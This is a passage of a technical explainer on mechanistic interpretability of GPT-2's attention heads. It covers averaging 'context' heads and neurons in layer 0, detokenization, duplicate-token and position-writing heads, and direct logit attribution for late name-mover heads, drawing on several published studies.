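Real tokens aren't independent, so Gibson also measured the denominators. In each text, he substituted "the" at each position in turn and calculated the denominator there. It was moderately stable within a text but differed between texts. A Java program stood out from the other texts, most clearly in L0H2. Across 1,000 texts from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, the values clustered around a common centre. They varied most for L0H0, L0H6 and L0H8, whose denominators depend on how many stop words are nearby.

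For prose with an ordinary share of stop words, a fixed denominator is wrong by up to about 25% in the worst heads, such as L0H6 and L0H8, and by much less in the others. This error is fairly benign because it scales the head's whole output by a single factor, leaving the relative weights of the tokens unchanged.

A stable denominator isn't evidence that training designed these heads to have one. Random content factors would average out just as well.

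The start of a text is an exception because the marker that separates documents has a large content factor. When the marker opens a text, it takes a disproportionate share of the attention weight for roughly the first 50 to 100 tokens. If it takes half, the average of the actual words enters the residual stream at half strength. Components that use the average therefore receive the same topic more weakly near the start of a text than later on.

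### Six heads as one average

Once the denominator of each head is a constant, $\bar D_h$, each token's contribution to the head's output no longer depends on the other tokens. The six kernels are also similar enough for a single median kernel to stand in for all of them. The combined output at position *i* is then

$$o_i\approx\sum_{j\le i}K_{ij}\,u(t_j),\qquad u(t)=\sum_h\frac{c_h(t)}{\bar D_h}\,W_O^hW_V^h\,\hat e_t$$

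where *t* is an entry in the vocabulary, $\hat e_t$ is its embedding after layer normalization, and the second sum runs over the six heads. The vector $u(t)$ is what the whole group would write if every position held the token *t*.

For example, suppose there are two heads, and $c_h/\bar D_h$ for "telescope" is 1.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If their OV circuits turn its embedding into (1, 0) and (0, 2) respectively, its combined vector is 1.2 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 2) = (1.2, 1.6). An occurrence with a kernel weight of 1% adds (0.012, 0.016) to the residual stream.

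The constants $\bar D_h$ depend on which words are common, so they can't be computed from the weights alone. Gibson takes them from one "calibration text" that has an ordinary share of stop words, with "the" as the current token at position 512. Given these constants, $u(t)$ can be computed from the weights for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, including those not in the calibration text.

The result is close to a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs but not the order. It would be an exact bag of words if the kernel were uniform and every token had its own dimension. However, each head outputs only 64 numbers, so the six together have at most 384 dimensions for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Later layers can't recover exact counts from the average, but they can still recover patterns that many words share.

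This strongly constrains what the first layer can represent. Leaving aside the duplicate-token heads, only the contextual heads and L0H11 pass on information from more than about seven tokens back. So any signal for language, sentiment or writing style in the stream at this point must come almost entirely from which words occur. A passage about topology and one about mathematics in general share much of their vocabulary, so their averages should be close. Reordering a passage's sentences should leave its average much the same, apart from changes in how recent each word is.

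### Why averaging brings out the context

Averaging over many words can give strong evidence of what a text is about, even though each word is usually weak evidence. Suppose each token has a score for how strongly it suggests astronomy. The scores average 0 in ordinary texts and 0.5 in astronomy texts, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. Averaging preserves the 0.5 difference between the two kinds of text but divides the standard deviation of the token-specific noise by the square root of the effective token count.

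The table shows how often such an average would classify a text correctly, assuming that half the texts are about astronomy, the errors are normally distributed and the cut-off is 0.25. The last column also assumes a correlation of 0.02 between the noise in any two tokens.

| Effective token count | Standard deviation, independent noise | Correct, independent noise | Correct, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
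| 1 | 2.00 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 61% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 89% | 77% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 99% | 80% |

Using one token is barely better than guessing, and so is using a local head that averages five. If the noise is independent across tokens, a contextual head with an effective count of 100 is right 89% of the time.

The last column is more realistic, since a name or quoted phrase can affect many tokens at once. Averaging preserves this shared noise along with the topic. Even a slight correlation removes most of the benefit of averaging 400 tokens instead of 100, so a moderate window may work almost as well as a longer one. A longer window may also include text from before the subject changed.

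### From the average to the first MLP

The MLP in layer 0 has 3,072 neurons. Each one takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the normalized stream, adds a bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. If *w* is a neuron's vector of input weights and *s* is the divisor in the layer normalization before the MLP, the six heads contribute

$$\sum_{j\le i}K_{ij}\,a(t_j),\qquad a(t)=\frac{w\cdot u(t)}{s}$$

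to its input. The divisor varies little for a given current token and position, so $a(t)$ is a fixed number for each token. Sorting the vocabulary by this number gives a list of the words that push the neuron up and a list of those that push it down.

The forum post *Positional kernels of attention heads* keeps a neuron if at least one token has a contribution above 5.0, which leaves about 100 of the 3,072. Gibson's paper is stricter. It applies the threshold to the token with the 20th largest contribution, so a neuron can't pass because of a few outlier tokens. Gibson chose the threshold to give a list of convenient length, so the number of neurons that pass is not an estimate of how many context neurons exist.

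The neuron would receive the full contribution of 5.0 only if that token filled the whole text. A single occurrence ten tokens back has a kernel weight of about 1.6%, so it adds 0.08.

Neuron 704 responds to Commonwealth English. Tokens that increase its activation include "British", "London", "£", "favour", "organisation" and "whilst". Tokens that decrease it include "color", "center", "program", "mom" and "Texas". The calibration text, which supplied the constants, did not activate this neuron, so the evidence for its role comes from the weights.

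Neuron 704 also shows why the token lists can be more informative than the usual method of finding the texts that activate a neuron most. Those texts are mainly price lists full of pound signs, and automated labelling has wrongly described it as a neuron about money. The pound sign is strong evidence of British text, so many pound signs together produce an extreme activation, but the neuron also responds to spelling.

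Neuron 300 responds to the same distinction, but the two neurons write to the residual stream in opposite directions. Their outputs may partly cancel, so a neuron's token list isn't enough to determine its net effect on the model.

Several other neurons have equally clear themes. Neuron 1710 responds to religious texts, neuron 508 to astronomy and neuron 1498 to computer code. Neuron 1121 is more unusual because tokens that contain an opening bracket raise it, while those that contain a closing bracket lower it by about as much. If an opening bracket counts as 1 and a closing bracket as −1, an opening bracket 20 tokens back adds 0.013 and a closing bracket five tokens back subtracts 0.018, which leaves −0.005. The average therefore gives a rough signal of whether a bracket is still open, but the signal is weak because a single bracket gets only 1% or 2% of the weight.

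### Evidence that adds up

These sums resemble Naive Bayes, a simple method for classifying texts that treats the words as independent pieces of evidence. To decide between British and American English, it calculates

$$\log\frac{P(\text{British}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{American}\mid\text{text})}=\log\frac{P(\text{British})}{P(\text{American})}+\sum_j\log\frac{P(t_j\mid\text{British})}{P(t_j\mid\text{American})}$$

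The neuron's bias is comparable to the first term on the right, and the contributions $a(t)$ are comparable to the terms in the sum. If "colour" is 20 times as common in British texts, each instance adds log 20, or 3.0, to the score. If "center" is 15 times as common in American texts, each instance subtracts log 15, or 2.7. A text with two instances of "colour", one of "center" and no other words that help distinguish the two kinds of text scores 3.3, which makes it 96% likely to be British if British and American texts are equally common.

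However, the heads compute an average, while Naive Bayes computes a sum. In a window of 100 equally weighted tokens, the same three words average to only 0.033, so the neuron needs large input weights to respond. This may be why contributions as large as 5.0 are common enough to serve as a threshold. An average also doesn't grow as evidence accumulates. Ten times as much text with the same mix of words would raise the Naive Bayes score from 3.3 to 33 but leave the average at 0.033. The neuron's input therefore measures how British the recent text is more than how certain the classification should be.

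Another reason the comparison is only an analogy is that Gibson didn't check whether the contributions match the logarithms of word frequencies in British and American texts.

Some neurons don't fit a single label. Neuron 1621 responds to 1917, 1918 and 1942 to 1944, which suggests the world wars, but also to "Sherman", an American Civil War general. The words that lower its activation suggest it may combine two signals, one for war and one against the twenty-first century. The heads can write a topic in any direction in the residual stream, and that direction need not match a single neuron.

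The published list is also selective. Gibson gave the top 50 tokens for each neuron to DeepSeek-R1, a language model, and asked it to name the topic, tolerate a few tokens that didn't fit and drop neurons with too many meaningless ones. He also left out neurons whose tokens reflected offensive stereotypes. The list shows that many neurons have recognisable themes, but not what proportion do.

### How well the approximation holds

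To test the approximation, Gibson replaced the token at each position with "the" and ran the model. He multiplied the six heads' actual combined output by each context neuron's input weights and compared the result with the prediction from the frozen average. On 1,000 OpenWebText texts, the median correlation across context neurons was 0.95, and the median fraction of variance unexplained was 0.14.

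A correlation of 0.9485 means that the predictions would leave 10% of the variance unexplained after the best linear correction. Uncorrected, they leave 14%, so part of the error is probably a consistent shift or a wrong scale. This agrees with the small systematic bias that Gibson reports for some neurons but can't fully explain. One known source is the Bible's unusual density of stop words, which makes the calibrated denominators a poor fit for that text, so the approximation consistently underestimates the heads' contribution to neuron 1710.

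The approximation is less reliable at individual positions. An estimate of neuron 1710's whole input, which also required rough approximations for the other heads, was typically off by about 0.5, though it still tended to predict correctly where the neuron became active. Such errors will largely disappear if later layers average the neuron's output again, but they matter if later layers use its exact value at one position.

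A more serious limitation is that all the token lists assume the current token is "the". Another token produces a different query, which can change the content factors and hence the vectors $u(t)$. These changes appear to be largest for L0H0 and L0H2. If the changes are large, the model has a different bag of words for each current token, and the single average describes only part of what the heads do. "The" is also an odd choice for L0H10, since every earlier "the" then counts as a duplicate, although this head's denominator was not among the least stable.

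The tests also stop at the inputs to the first MLP. Gibson didn't ablate the six heads as a group, so his results show what the heads write and which neurons receive it, but not how much GPT-2's predictions depend on it. Comparing mean ablation with replacement by the frozen average could show this. If only mean ablation raised the loss on ordinary text, that would be good evidence that the model relies on the bag of words. Unlike Adler and colleagues' mean field, the frozen average preserves the preference for recent words.

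The analysis also comes from a single author, who developed it in forum posts before writing it up as a paper. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

### Tests in other models

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, provide the closest thing to an independent test, although their aim was to make training cheaper. They trained models with the same layout as GPT-2 small, 12 layers of 12 heads, on texts of 4,096 tokens. Halfway through training, they chose the 36 heads whose attention patterns varied least from text to text and gave each of them a fixed pattern:

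$$\hat P_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big(\alpha(j)+\rho(i-j)\big)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\big(\alpha(m)+\rho(i-m)\big)}$$

The function $\alpha$ depends on the earlier token's position, and $\rho$ depends on its distance from the current token. In effect, the attention pattern depends only on position. The value vectors still come from the text, but the heads can only average them with weights fixed in advance.

After the rest of training, perplexity was 0.77% higher than in a normal model, an increase in loss of less than 0.01 nats. When Li and colleagues fixed the patterns only after training finished, perplexity rose by 8.2%, or about 0.08 nats of loss. The second figure is the better guide to GPT-2, which had no chance to adapt to fixed patterns. It suggests that the small content-dependent part of these heads matters to a finished model. Gibson's approximation keeps part of that dependence by giving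 each token its own content factor.

The heads that Li and colleagues selected were mostly in the early layers, and they were more diffuse than other heads in the same layers. This is partly a result of selecting heads whose attention weights varied little. When a head spreads its attention over thousands of tokens, every weight is tiny, so the weights can't vary much in absolute terms. But even after controlling for a head's layer and entropy, low variance still predicted that fixing the head would do less immediate harm. Most of the selection was also settled early. Of the 36 heads selected a quarter of the way through training, 30 or 31 were still selected at the halfway point.

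These heads average over much more text than the ones in GPT-2 small. They put 19% of their attention on the last 64 tokens, whereas a kernel with a decay constant of 50 puts 72% there. The experiment supports the general claim that early heads can be useful even when their attention barely depends on content, but it doesn't confirm the fifty-token window.

Perplexity rose by 2.5% when Li and colleagues fixed the patterns of half the heads, and by 3.0% when they removed those heads entirely. The averages therefore help, but a model that continues to train performs almost as well without them. The exact shape of the kernel matters even less. With a quarter of the heads fixed, patterns based on random position preferences raised perplexity by just under 0.8%, compared with 0.66% for the fitted patterns in the same set of runs.

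Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. This makes it harder to separate position from content. A rotary head could in principle attend more to one word than another at even positions and do the reverse at odd ones, and in a preliminary look at the Pythia models, Gibson couldn't rule out something similar. T5 and models that use ALiBi are easier to analyse than GPT-2 because they add a bias for distance to each attention score, and the position factor follows directly from that bias.

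But rotary embeddings also make broad heads easy to build, because different pairs of dimensions rotate at different speeds. In a typical head with 64 rotated dimensions, the fastest pair makes almost eight full turns over 50 tokens, while the slowest turns by less than half a degree. A head that relies on the slow pairs barely distinguishes a token 5 positions back from one 50 positions back.

Li and colleagues trained models with rotary positions and models with learned ones. In both, the compact formula with $\alpha$ and $\rho$ worked almost exactly as well as the full average attention pattern, with final perplexities within 0.014% of each other. This shows that a purely positional pattern is a workable replacement in rotary models too, but it doesn't rule out the word-specific position effects that concern Gibson, because averaging over texts could hide them.

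They also tried the replacement on Qwen3-4B, an already trained model that uses rotary position embeddings, without retraining it. Replacing the attention patterns of 10% of its heads with fixed ones changed accuracy on five tasks by between −1.13 and +0.33 percentage points, with an average loss of 0.37 points. Replacing a larger share of heads reduced accuracy more.

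## Other work done by broad heads in the early layers

A broad head in the early layers might average the recent text, but researchers have also suggested that early heads join the pieces of split words, process syntax, find repeated tokens or track position. Each of these jobs would produce a different attention pattern.

| Proposed job | Predicted attention pattern |
|---|---|
| Joining word pieces | Most weight on the one or two tokens just before the current one, if they belong to the same word or phrase |
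| Processing syntax | Most weight on grammatically related words, such as a verb's subject, wherever they are |
| Finding repeated tokens | Nearly all weight on earlier copies of the current token, with a broad pattern only if there are none |
| Tracking position | Nearly the same pattern on every text, whether broad or narrow |

### Joining word pieces

GPT-2's tokenizer can split "Tokyo" into "Tok" and "yo", and "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian". These pieces don't mean much alone, so some early component has to combine them, which researchers call detokenization. A head can contribute by attending from the last piece of a word to the pieces before it.

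Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for this behaviour in the weights of GPT-2 small's first layer. They started from the four-part score of tokens and positions and added two parts that come from the query bias:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{e_i^TWe_j+p_i^TWp_j+p_i^TWe_j+e_i^TWp_j}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}+\frac{b_Q^TW_Ke_j+b_Q^TW_Kp_j}{\sigma_j}$$

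Here $\sigma_i$ is the divisor that layer normalization applies at position *i*. The matrices and the bias absorb the rest of the normalization. Kamoda and colleagues tested how much each term matters by removing it from the score and measuring how much the attention pattern changed.

| Term | Depends on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $e_i^TWe_j$ | Both tokens | Large: favours tokens that form a word or phrase with the current one or, in some heads, copies of it |
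| $p_i^TWp_j$ | Both positions | Large: varies in waves, but is high for nearby tokens |
| $b_Q^TW_Kp_j$ | Earlier position | Large: rises steadily towards the current token |
| $b_Q^TW_Ke_j$ | Earlier token | Large: favours rare tokens, most clearly in L0H7 |
| $p_i^TWe_j$ and $e_i^TWp_j$ | One token and one position | Smaller |

The steady rise in $b_Q^TW_Kp_j$ helps explain the decaying kernels, because a softmax turns a linear rise into an exponential one. If this term rises by 0.16 per token before the division by 8, the attention weight decays with a constant of 50 tokens. If it rises by 1.6 per token, the constant is 5 tokens, so the same kind of term can produce a broad or a local kernel depending on its slope.

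The token-pair term, $e_i^TWe_j$, gives good examples of detokenization. When the current token is "iens", L0H4 and L0H7 both give " sap" the highest score of all 50,257 tokens, which matches the word "sapiens". L0H3 ranks "Tok" first for "yo". L0H7 also responds to longer units, such as "North Korea", "Albert Einstein" and "aluminum chloride".

Kamoda and colleagues then scored every head on how well its token-pair term ranks the tokens that often come just before the current one in OpenWebText. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Sorting the heads by the kernels Gibson found gives a less clear result than the examples suggest.

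| Positional kernel | Heads and ranking scores |
|---|---|
| About the last five tokens | L0H7 0.88, L0H4 0.69, L0H3 0.63 |
| Decays over about 50 tokens | L0H6 0.79, L0H0 0.73, L0H10 0.62, L0H2 0.55, L0H8 0.44, L0H1 0.40, L0H9 0.40 |
| Nearly uniform | L0H11 0.81, L0H5 0.29 |

L0H7 has the highest score, but three broad heads score higher than L0H4 and L0H3. On this measure alone, broad heads look like reasonable candidates for joining word pieces.

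However, the score depends only on how a head ranks the tokens, not on how much more attention the likely partners get. Suppose a head has to give half its attention to the previous token. If position alone would spread its attention evenly over five tokens, the previous token starts with 20% and needs a content factor four times that of the others. With a decay constant of 50, it starts with 1.9% and needs a factor of about 50. With a uniform kernel over 512 tokens, it needs a factor of 511. Content has a mostly weak effect in the averaging heads, so their good rankings probably do little to concentrate their attention. A head that favours common words in general might also score well, since common words appear in many frequent pairs.

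Word joining therefore explains the local heads L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7 much better than the diffuse ones. This fits a measurement by Adler and colleagues, who ran GPT-2 small on repeated strings of random tokens, where neighbouring tokens seldom form words. L0H7 gave the previous token 19% of its attention, about what an even split among five tokens would give. With no word to join, the position terms alone could account for that figure.

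The weights don't fully explain detokenization. Many words are a single token and need no joining, but Kamoda and colleagues don't identify what would stop the heads from attending to the previous token in those cases. They also analysed where the heads attend, not what the heads write, so the scores can't show that a head's output represents the whole word. Detokenization probably continues in later layers.

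### Whether early layers mainly process nearby text

If tokens are often only fragments of words, a model might sensibly join them before using text from further back. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this idea in a series of posts called *Fact Finding*. They hypothesised that roughly the first 10–20% of layers specialise in local text, and that information from more than about ten tokens back arrives in later layers.

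The team recorded the residual stream at a token in ordinary prompts, then cut each prompt down to its last few tokens and recorded the stream at the same token again. If a layer has used only nearby text, the two vectors should be almost the same. The team subtracted the average vector over all tokens before calculating cosine similarity, because a large shared component would make any two vectors look alike.

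With five tokens of context, similarity declined gradually until about layer 10 of a little over thirty, then roughly levelled off. But it was below 1 even in the early layers, and ten tokens of context usually didn't bring it close to 1 either. The team called this a "soft specialisation".

Nearby tokens clearly have an effect early in the stream. When the team kept only the current token and a start marker, similarity was much lower, even after layer 0. They ran this test to check an alternative explanation, that the current token dominates the early stream and removing any context would therefore make little difference.

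A reader objected that the experiment doesn't show specialisation by distance. The curves for five and ten tokens of context fell almost in parallel, which suggests that tokens five to ten places back enter the residual stream in the same layers as closer ones. The ten-token curve also fell mostly in the early layers, so the more distant text seems to enter there. The reply was that five and ten tokens are both short distances, and the claim is only that early layers attend less to text about 100 tokens back. The reader then asked why the team hadn't tested longer contexts.

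The objection seems right about what the experiment can show. Cutting the context to ten tokens removes everything further back, so the experiment can't distinguish attention to the last 30 tokens from attention to the last 300. Contexts of 50 and 100 tokens would better test the claim in the reply.

GPT-2 small would be a difficult case for the hypothesis. A kernel with a decay constant of 50 puts only 18% of its weight on the last ten tokens, so limiting attention to those tokens would remove most of what the six averaging heads in layer 0 use. The reader also suggested measuring attention distance directly. Vig and Belinkov measured it in GPT-2 small and found the shortest distances in layers 2 to 4 rather than layer 0, which is evidence against the idea that the model starts with strictly local attention.

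The cut also affected some kinds of token more than others. After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, similarity was extremely high for alphabetic tokens other than common words (a group that includes word fragments), lower for common words, and substantially lower for punctuation. The team suggested that the model has to join fragments before it can do much else with them, while common words already have a clear meaning. Commas might collect information about a whole clause, and an early full stop might act as an attention sink in one version of the prompt but not the other. These explanations are guesses, but the differences show that whether a layer is local can depend on the token.

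### Syntax

The suggestion that evenly spread attention in the early layers helps GPT-2 XL work out syntax came from attention patterns on short prompts, not from a test of grammar. Syntax depends on word order, which an even average mostly discards, so a first-layer head that averages evenly can barely distinguish "The dog chased the cat" from "The cat chased the dog".

Vig and Belinkov found that many heads in the first layers of GPT-2 small have attention patterns that depend on position and barely change with the words. A head that links each verb to its subject would instead need to attend to different positions in different sentences.

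*Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2* cites evidence that GPT-2 small represents parts of speech in earlier layers and syntactic dependencies, such as the link between a verb and its subject, in later ones. This is only limited evidence of early grammatical processing, because many words have the same part of speech almost every time they occur, and the model could get much of that information from the token embedding without any attention. Finding information in a layer also doesn't identify the head that put it there.

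In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the joined outputs of all the heads in each layer of GPT-2 small, before the multiplication by $W_O$. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few vectors chosen from a large set. Each vector in the set is called a feature, and ideally it represents one recognisable thing, such as "this text is about cars".

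Joining the outputs lets them divide each feature into one slice per head. If $d_{i,k}$ is head *k*'s slice of feature *i*, the head's share of the feature is

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

For each of the 144 heads, they examined the ten features with the largest shares and looked for a common theme. They describe layers 0 to 3 as mainly syntactic, but many of these features respond to something much simpler than sentence structure. Some respond to a single token, such as "of" or a Roman numeral, and others to pairs of tokens, such as "S" and whatever follows it.

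Features closer to grammar appear in layers 2 and 3. L2H9 responds to an entity followed by a description of what it did, and L3H2 to the subjects of certain predicates. Gibson's maps show many local kernels in these layers, so even if early heads process syntax, the evidence doesn't connect that work with diffuse attention.

The survey gives better support for averaging. Layer 0 has features for cars, Apple products and solar power, among others. L0H8 and L0H9 are two of the six averaging heads. The features of L0H9 track long-range context such as headlines and lists, and six of the ten features for L0H8 also track context.

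But the method probably understates this kind of work. It selects features that come mostly from one head, while the six averaging heads write a combined signal. If all six contributed equally to a topic feature, each would account for only 17% of it, and the feature might not be among any head's top ten. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their survey misses behaviour spread across several heads.

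The layer 0 autoencoder may also be less accurate than it seems. Replacing the layer's attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 99% of the benefit that the output has over zero ablation, with only about three features active at a time. But zero ablation removes a diffuse head's large constant part as well as its information about the text. The autoencoder's bias term can supply the constant, so some of the 99% may come from that. The same autoencoder had noticeable errors on sentences like the one about Mary and John.

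### Finding repeated tokens

L0H5 in GPT-2 small has a nearly uniform kernel, but content largely determines where it attends. On repeated strings of random tokens, Adler and colleagues found that it gave 72% of its attention to earlier occurrences of the current token. In the survey by Kissane and colleagues, nine of the head's ten main features also concern duplicates.

If the string repeats only once, matching identical tokens can't explain the 72% by itself. The current token matches both itself and the earlier copy, so a uniform kernel would give each the same weight, at most half. Something else, perhaps a position term, must then lower the current token's score.

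In the first layer, value vectors depend only on the token and its position, so an earlier copy of a token provides almost the same vector as the current token, apart from the position part. A duplicate-token head that attends to the current token when there is no copy, and to the copy when there is one, would therefore write nearly the same thing in both cases. If the head instead spreads its attention when there is no copy, its output changes from an average of value vectors across the text to the vector of one token when a copy appears. Later layers could use that difference to detect a repeat.

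On this reading, L0H5 would attend diffusely when the current word has not appeared earlier in the text. The head could therefore look diffuse on a short prompt with no repeated words and sharp on a long text that repeats most of its words. Some of the even attention on GPT-2 XL's short prompts could come from such heads, although nobody has checked.

L0H1 is a duplicate-token head that works differently. On ordinary text, it mostly attends to the current token, according to Kamoda and colleagues. Its token-pair scores range from −47 to 127 before division by 8, while one of its position terms has a range of about 40, so an identical token easily outweighs a nearby one.

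In the mean-field comparison, L0H1 and L0H5 have the lowest average deviations in the model, 0.001 and 0.003, although both can attend very sharply. A duplicate-token head writes much the same vector each time a given token is repeated, so its average behaviour predicts its output well.

### Tracking position

A diffuse head can carry information about position. Suppose each token's value vector includes a number equal to its position. A head that averages evenly over all tokens so far would write about 50 at position 100 and about 100 at position 200, so later layers could recover the current token's position. A narrow head could also provide this information by copying the number from the previous token.

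Adler and colleagues found five heads in GPT-2 small that write position information: L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10 and L2H7. They noticed these heads because their outputs are unusually far from the mean field, which ignores position. They subtracted from each head's output its average for the same current token. A smooth function of position fitted to the remainder explained 90–99% of its variance. A linear function of GPT-2's position vectors explained 61–67%, compared with 13% or less in the layer 1 heads that don't carry position.

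The five heads write similar information but attend in very different ways.

| Head | Where it attends |
|---|---|
| L1H2 | The nearest tokens, typically one place back |
| L1H3, L1H8, L2H7 | Mostly the marker that opens the text |
| L1H10 | Between 0 and 161 tokens back, depending on the position |

Only L1H10 attends widely, and the evidence that its pattern is diffuse is incomplete. The distance to the token it attends to has a standard deviation of 70 tokens across positions, which could come from a broad pattern or from a sharp one focused on different tokens.

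Attention breadth also seems to make little difference to what these heads write. L1H2 attends locally and L1H10 doesn't, but 85% of the positional part of L1H10's output, weighted by variance, lies in the directions that L1H2 uses.

The three heads that attend to the opening marker might seem unable to track position, because the marker's value vector is the same whichever later token attends to it. But the amount of attention they give it changes. If *b* is the marker's value vector after the OV circuit, $a(p)$ is its attention weight at position *p*, and $r(p)$ is the weighted average over all the other tokens, the head writes

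$$h(p)=a(p)\,b+\big(1-a(p)\big)\,r(p)$$

Suppose the weight on the marker falls from 0.9 near the start of a text to 0.6 further on, and *b* is (10, 0). The marker's contribution then falls from (9, 0) to (6, 0), so its size indicates how far the text has gone. The weight does fall as the text goes on in L1H3 and L1H8, but it rises in L2H7. GPT-2's position vectors predict between 91% and 99.6% of the variation in the weight, depending on the head.

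By itself, the weight on the marker explains 23–41% of the variance in the three heads' outputs. Much of the rest comes from changes in how the heads distribute their remaining attention among nearby tokens.

GPT-2 already adds a position vector to every token, so it isn't obvious why the model needs a second positional signal. The heads don't seem to merely amplify the original one. Adler and colleagues found that less than a fifth of the positional output of any of the five heads lies in the directions that the original vectors mainly use. The new signal is also about as large as the original or larger. As a possible explanation for the second signal, they speculate that the new directions are easier to use because they contain little information about the words.

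To test whether the model uses the signal, Adler and colleagues removed 20 dimensions from the five heads' outputs but left the original position vectors in the stream. These dimensions contained 88% of the positional variance in the heads' combined output. Loss rose by only 0.0117 nats, but it rose even less in the controls: 0.0003 when they removed the same dimensions from layer 1 heads that don't write to them, and 0.0011 when they removed 20 random dimensions. Removing the heads' positional dimensions changed attention patterns mainly in layer 2, so heads there probably use the signal.

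The increase in loss depended on what the model had to predict.

| Token to predict | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Part of a number | +0.028 |
| Start of a word | +0.016 |
| Punctuation | +0.002 |
| Continuation of a split word | −0.006 |

The signal therefore helps most with numbers and doesn't help complete split words. Adler and colleagues interpret it as helping the model continue sequences, such as numbered lists, rather than detokenize.

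The five position-writing heads don't explain diffuse early heads in general. Four of them aren't good examples of wide attention, and the analysis covers only GPT-2 small at positions up to about 190. Adler and colleagues found no similar group in Gemma-2-2B, whose rotary position embeddings keep absolute position out of the value vectors.

### Heads with several jobs

Different methods sometimes give the same head different labels. Adler and colleagues say L1H8 and L2H7 write position, but Kissane and colleagues describe both as tracking context. L0H1 finds duplicates on random strings, but six of its ten main features concern the word "of". Its token-pair term ranks " Barack" third among possible partners for " Obama", which looks like phrase joining.

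These labels don't necessarily conflict. A smooth function of position explains nearly all the variance in L1H8's output, but the remaining variance could contain some information about the topic. A sparse autoencoder is better suited to features that are present or absent than to gradually changing values, so it could miss the position signal. And "of" recurs so often in English that a duplicate-token head would have many chances to respond to it.

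Most heads in GPT-2 small may have more than one job. Kissane and colleagues found only 14 of 144 heads whose ten main features all seemed related, and they regard even those as only candidates for having a single job, because ten features are a small sample. The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. They classified L5H10 as having several because its features concern unrelated topics, but they note that it could have the single job of tracking context.

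Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a clear case of one early head doing several jobs in Claude Haiku 3.5, a newer model from Anthropic. Earlier work had identified the head as part of a mechanism for counting the characters in a line, where it attends from one line break to the previous one. On a wider range of text, it also attends from the second piece of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret", and joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

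The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three jobs. Luger and colleagues treat the clusters as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, because the directions in which the vectors vary most may not be the ones that affect attention. They suggest a more direct test of splitting the head into several heads with one job each and checking whether together they reproduce the original.

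Even a correct label can be too broad. The head's attention patterns suggested that it joins all years from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year separately in the same prompt, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

This head attends sharply in all three roles, which made them fairly easy to separate. The clusters came from pairs of tokens for which the head moves an unusually large vector. A diffuse head has few such pairs, so if it has several roles, researchers would have to compare whole texts to separate them.

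## What the heads of the last layers do

Diffuse attention in the last layers of GPT-2 XL may help fit the prediction to the surrounding text, perhaps by shifting probability towards words that suit the syntax. This is a guess based on attention patterns, and the other evidence for it is indirect. In GPT-2 small, classifiers identify the next token's grammatical role much better from the later half of the layers than from the earlier half. This suggests that the later half prepares the output, but it doesn't show that diffuse attention is involved.

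No published analysis of the last layers is as complete as Gibson's analysis of layer 0. A first-layer head receives only a token embedding and a position vector, so most of its behaviour follows from the weights, whereas a last-layer head receives the combined output of everything below it. The last-layer head's output is easier to study, however, because the model does little further processing before making a prediction.

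### From a head's output to the logits

In GPT-2 XL, only three things process the output of a head in layer 47: that layer's MLP, the final layer normalization and the unembedding. The final normalization subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by a number *S* and applies a learned scale. If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token *t*, adjusted for the mean and the scale, then

$$\text{logit}_t=\frac{u_t\cdot x_{\text{final}}}{S}+b_t$$

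where $b_t$ is a constant. Because the final stream $x_{\text{final}}$ is a sum, each head has its own term in the logit:

$$\text{direct effect on }t=\frac{u_t\cdot h_i}{S}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,\big(u_t\cdot W_OW_V\,x_j\big)$$

Calculating this term is called direct logit attribution. Suppose a head writes (2, 0.5), like head B in the four-token example, and *S* is 10. If the vector for "Mary" is (5, 2) and the one for "John" is (1, 4), the head adds 1.1 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.4 to that of "John". The difference of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of "Mary" over "John". Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output.

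The sum on the right is especially useful for diffuse heads because it gives the contribution of each earlier token. Suppose a head attends equally to 200 tokens. If 60 of them would each raise a logit by 5 if it had all the attention, and the other 140 would not change it, the head raises the logit by 1.5. No single token accounts for much of this increase, but we can still list the 60 tokens and look for what they have in common.

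Direct logit attribution treats *S* as fixed and leaves out the last MLP. If *x* is the stream entering that MLP without the head's output, the effect through the MLP is

$$\frac{u_t\cdot\big[\text{MLP}(x+h_i)-\text{MLP}(x)\big]}{S}$$

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) measured the norm of MLP outputs in 11 models, including all four sizes of GPT-2, and found that it peaks in the final layers. A diffuse head whose average activates some of the neurons in these MLPs could therefore have a large effect on the prediction through them, even if its direct effect is almost zero.

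### Name movers and their backups

The best-known late heads in GPT-2 small are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, which help the model predict the correct name in sentences about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues call them name movers because they attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output.

These heads attend sharply, giving the right name 0.59 of their attention on average, while an even spread over the 14 tokens of the example sentence would give each token 0.07. The more attention one of these heads gives a name, the further its output points along that name's unembedding vector, with a correlation above 0.81. This comparison omits the division by *S*, but Wang and colleagues got similar results when they approximated the normalization.

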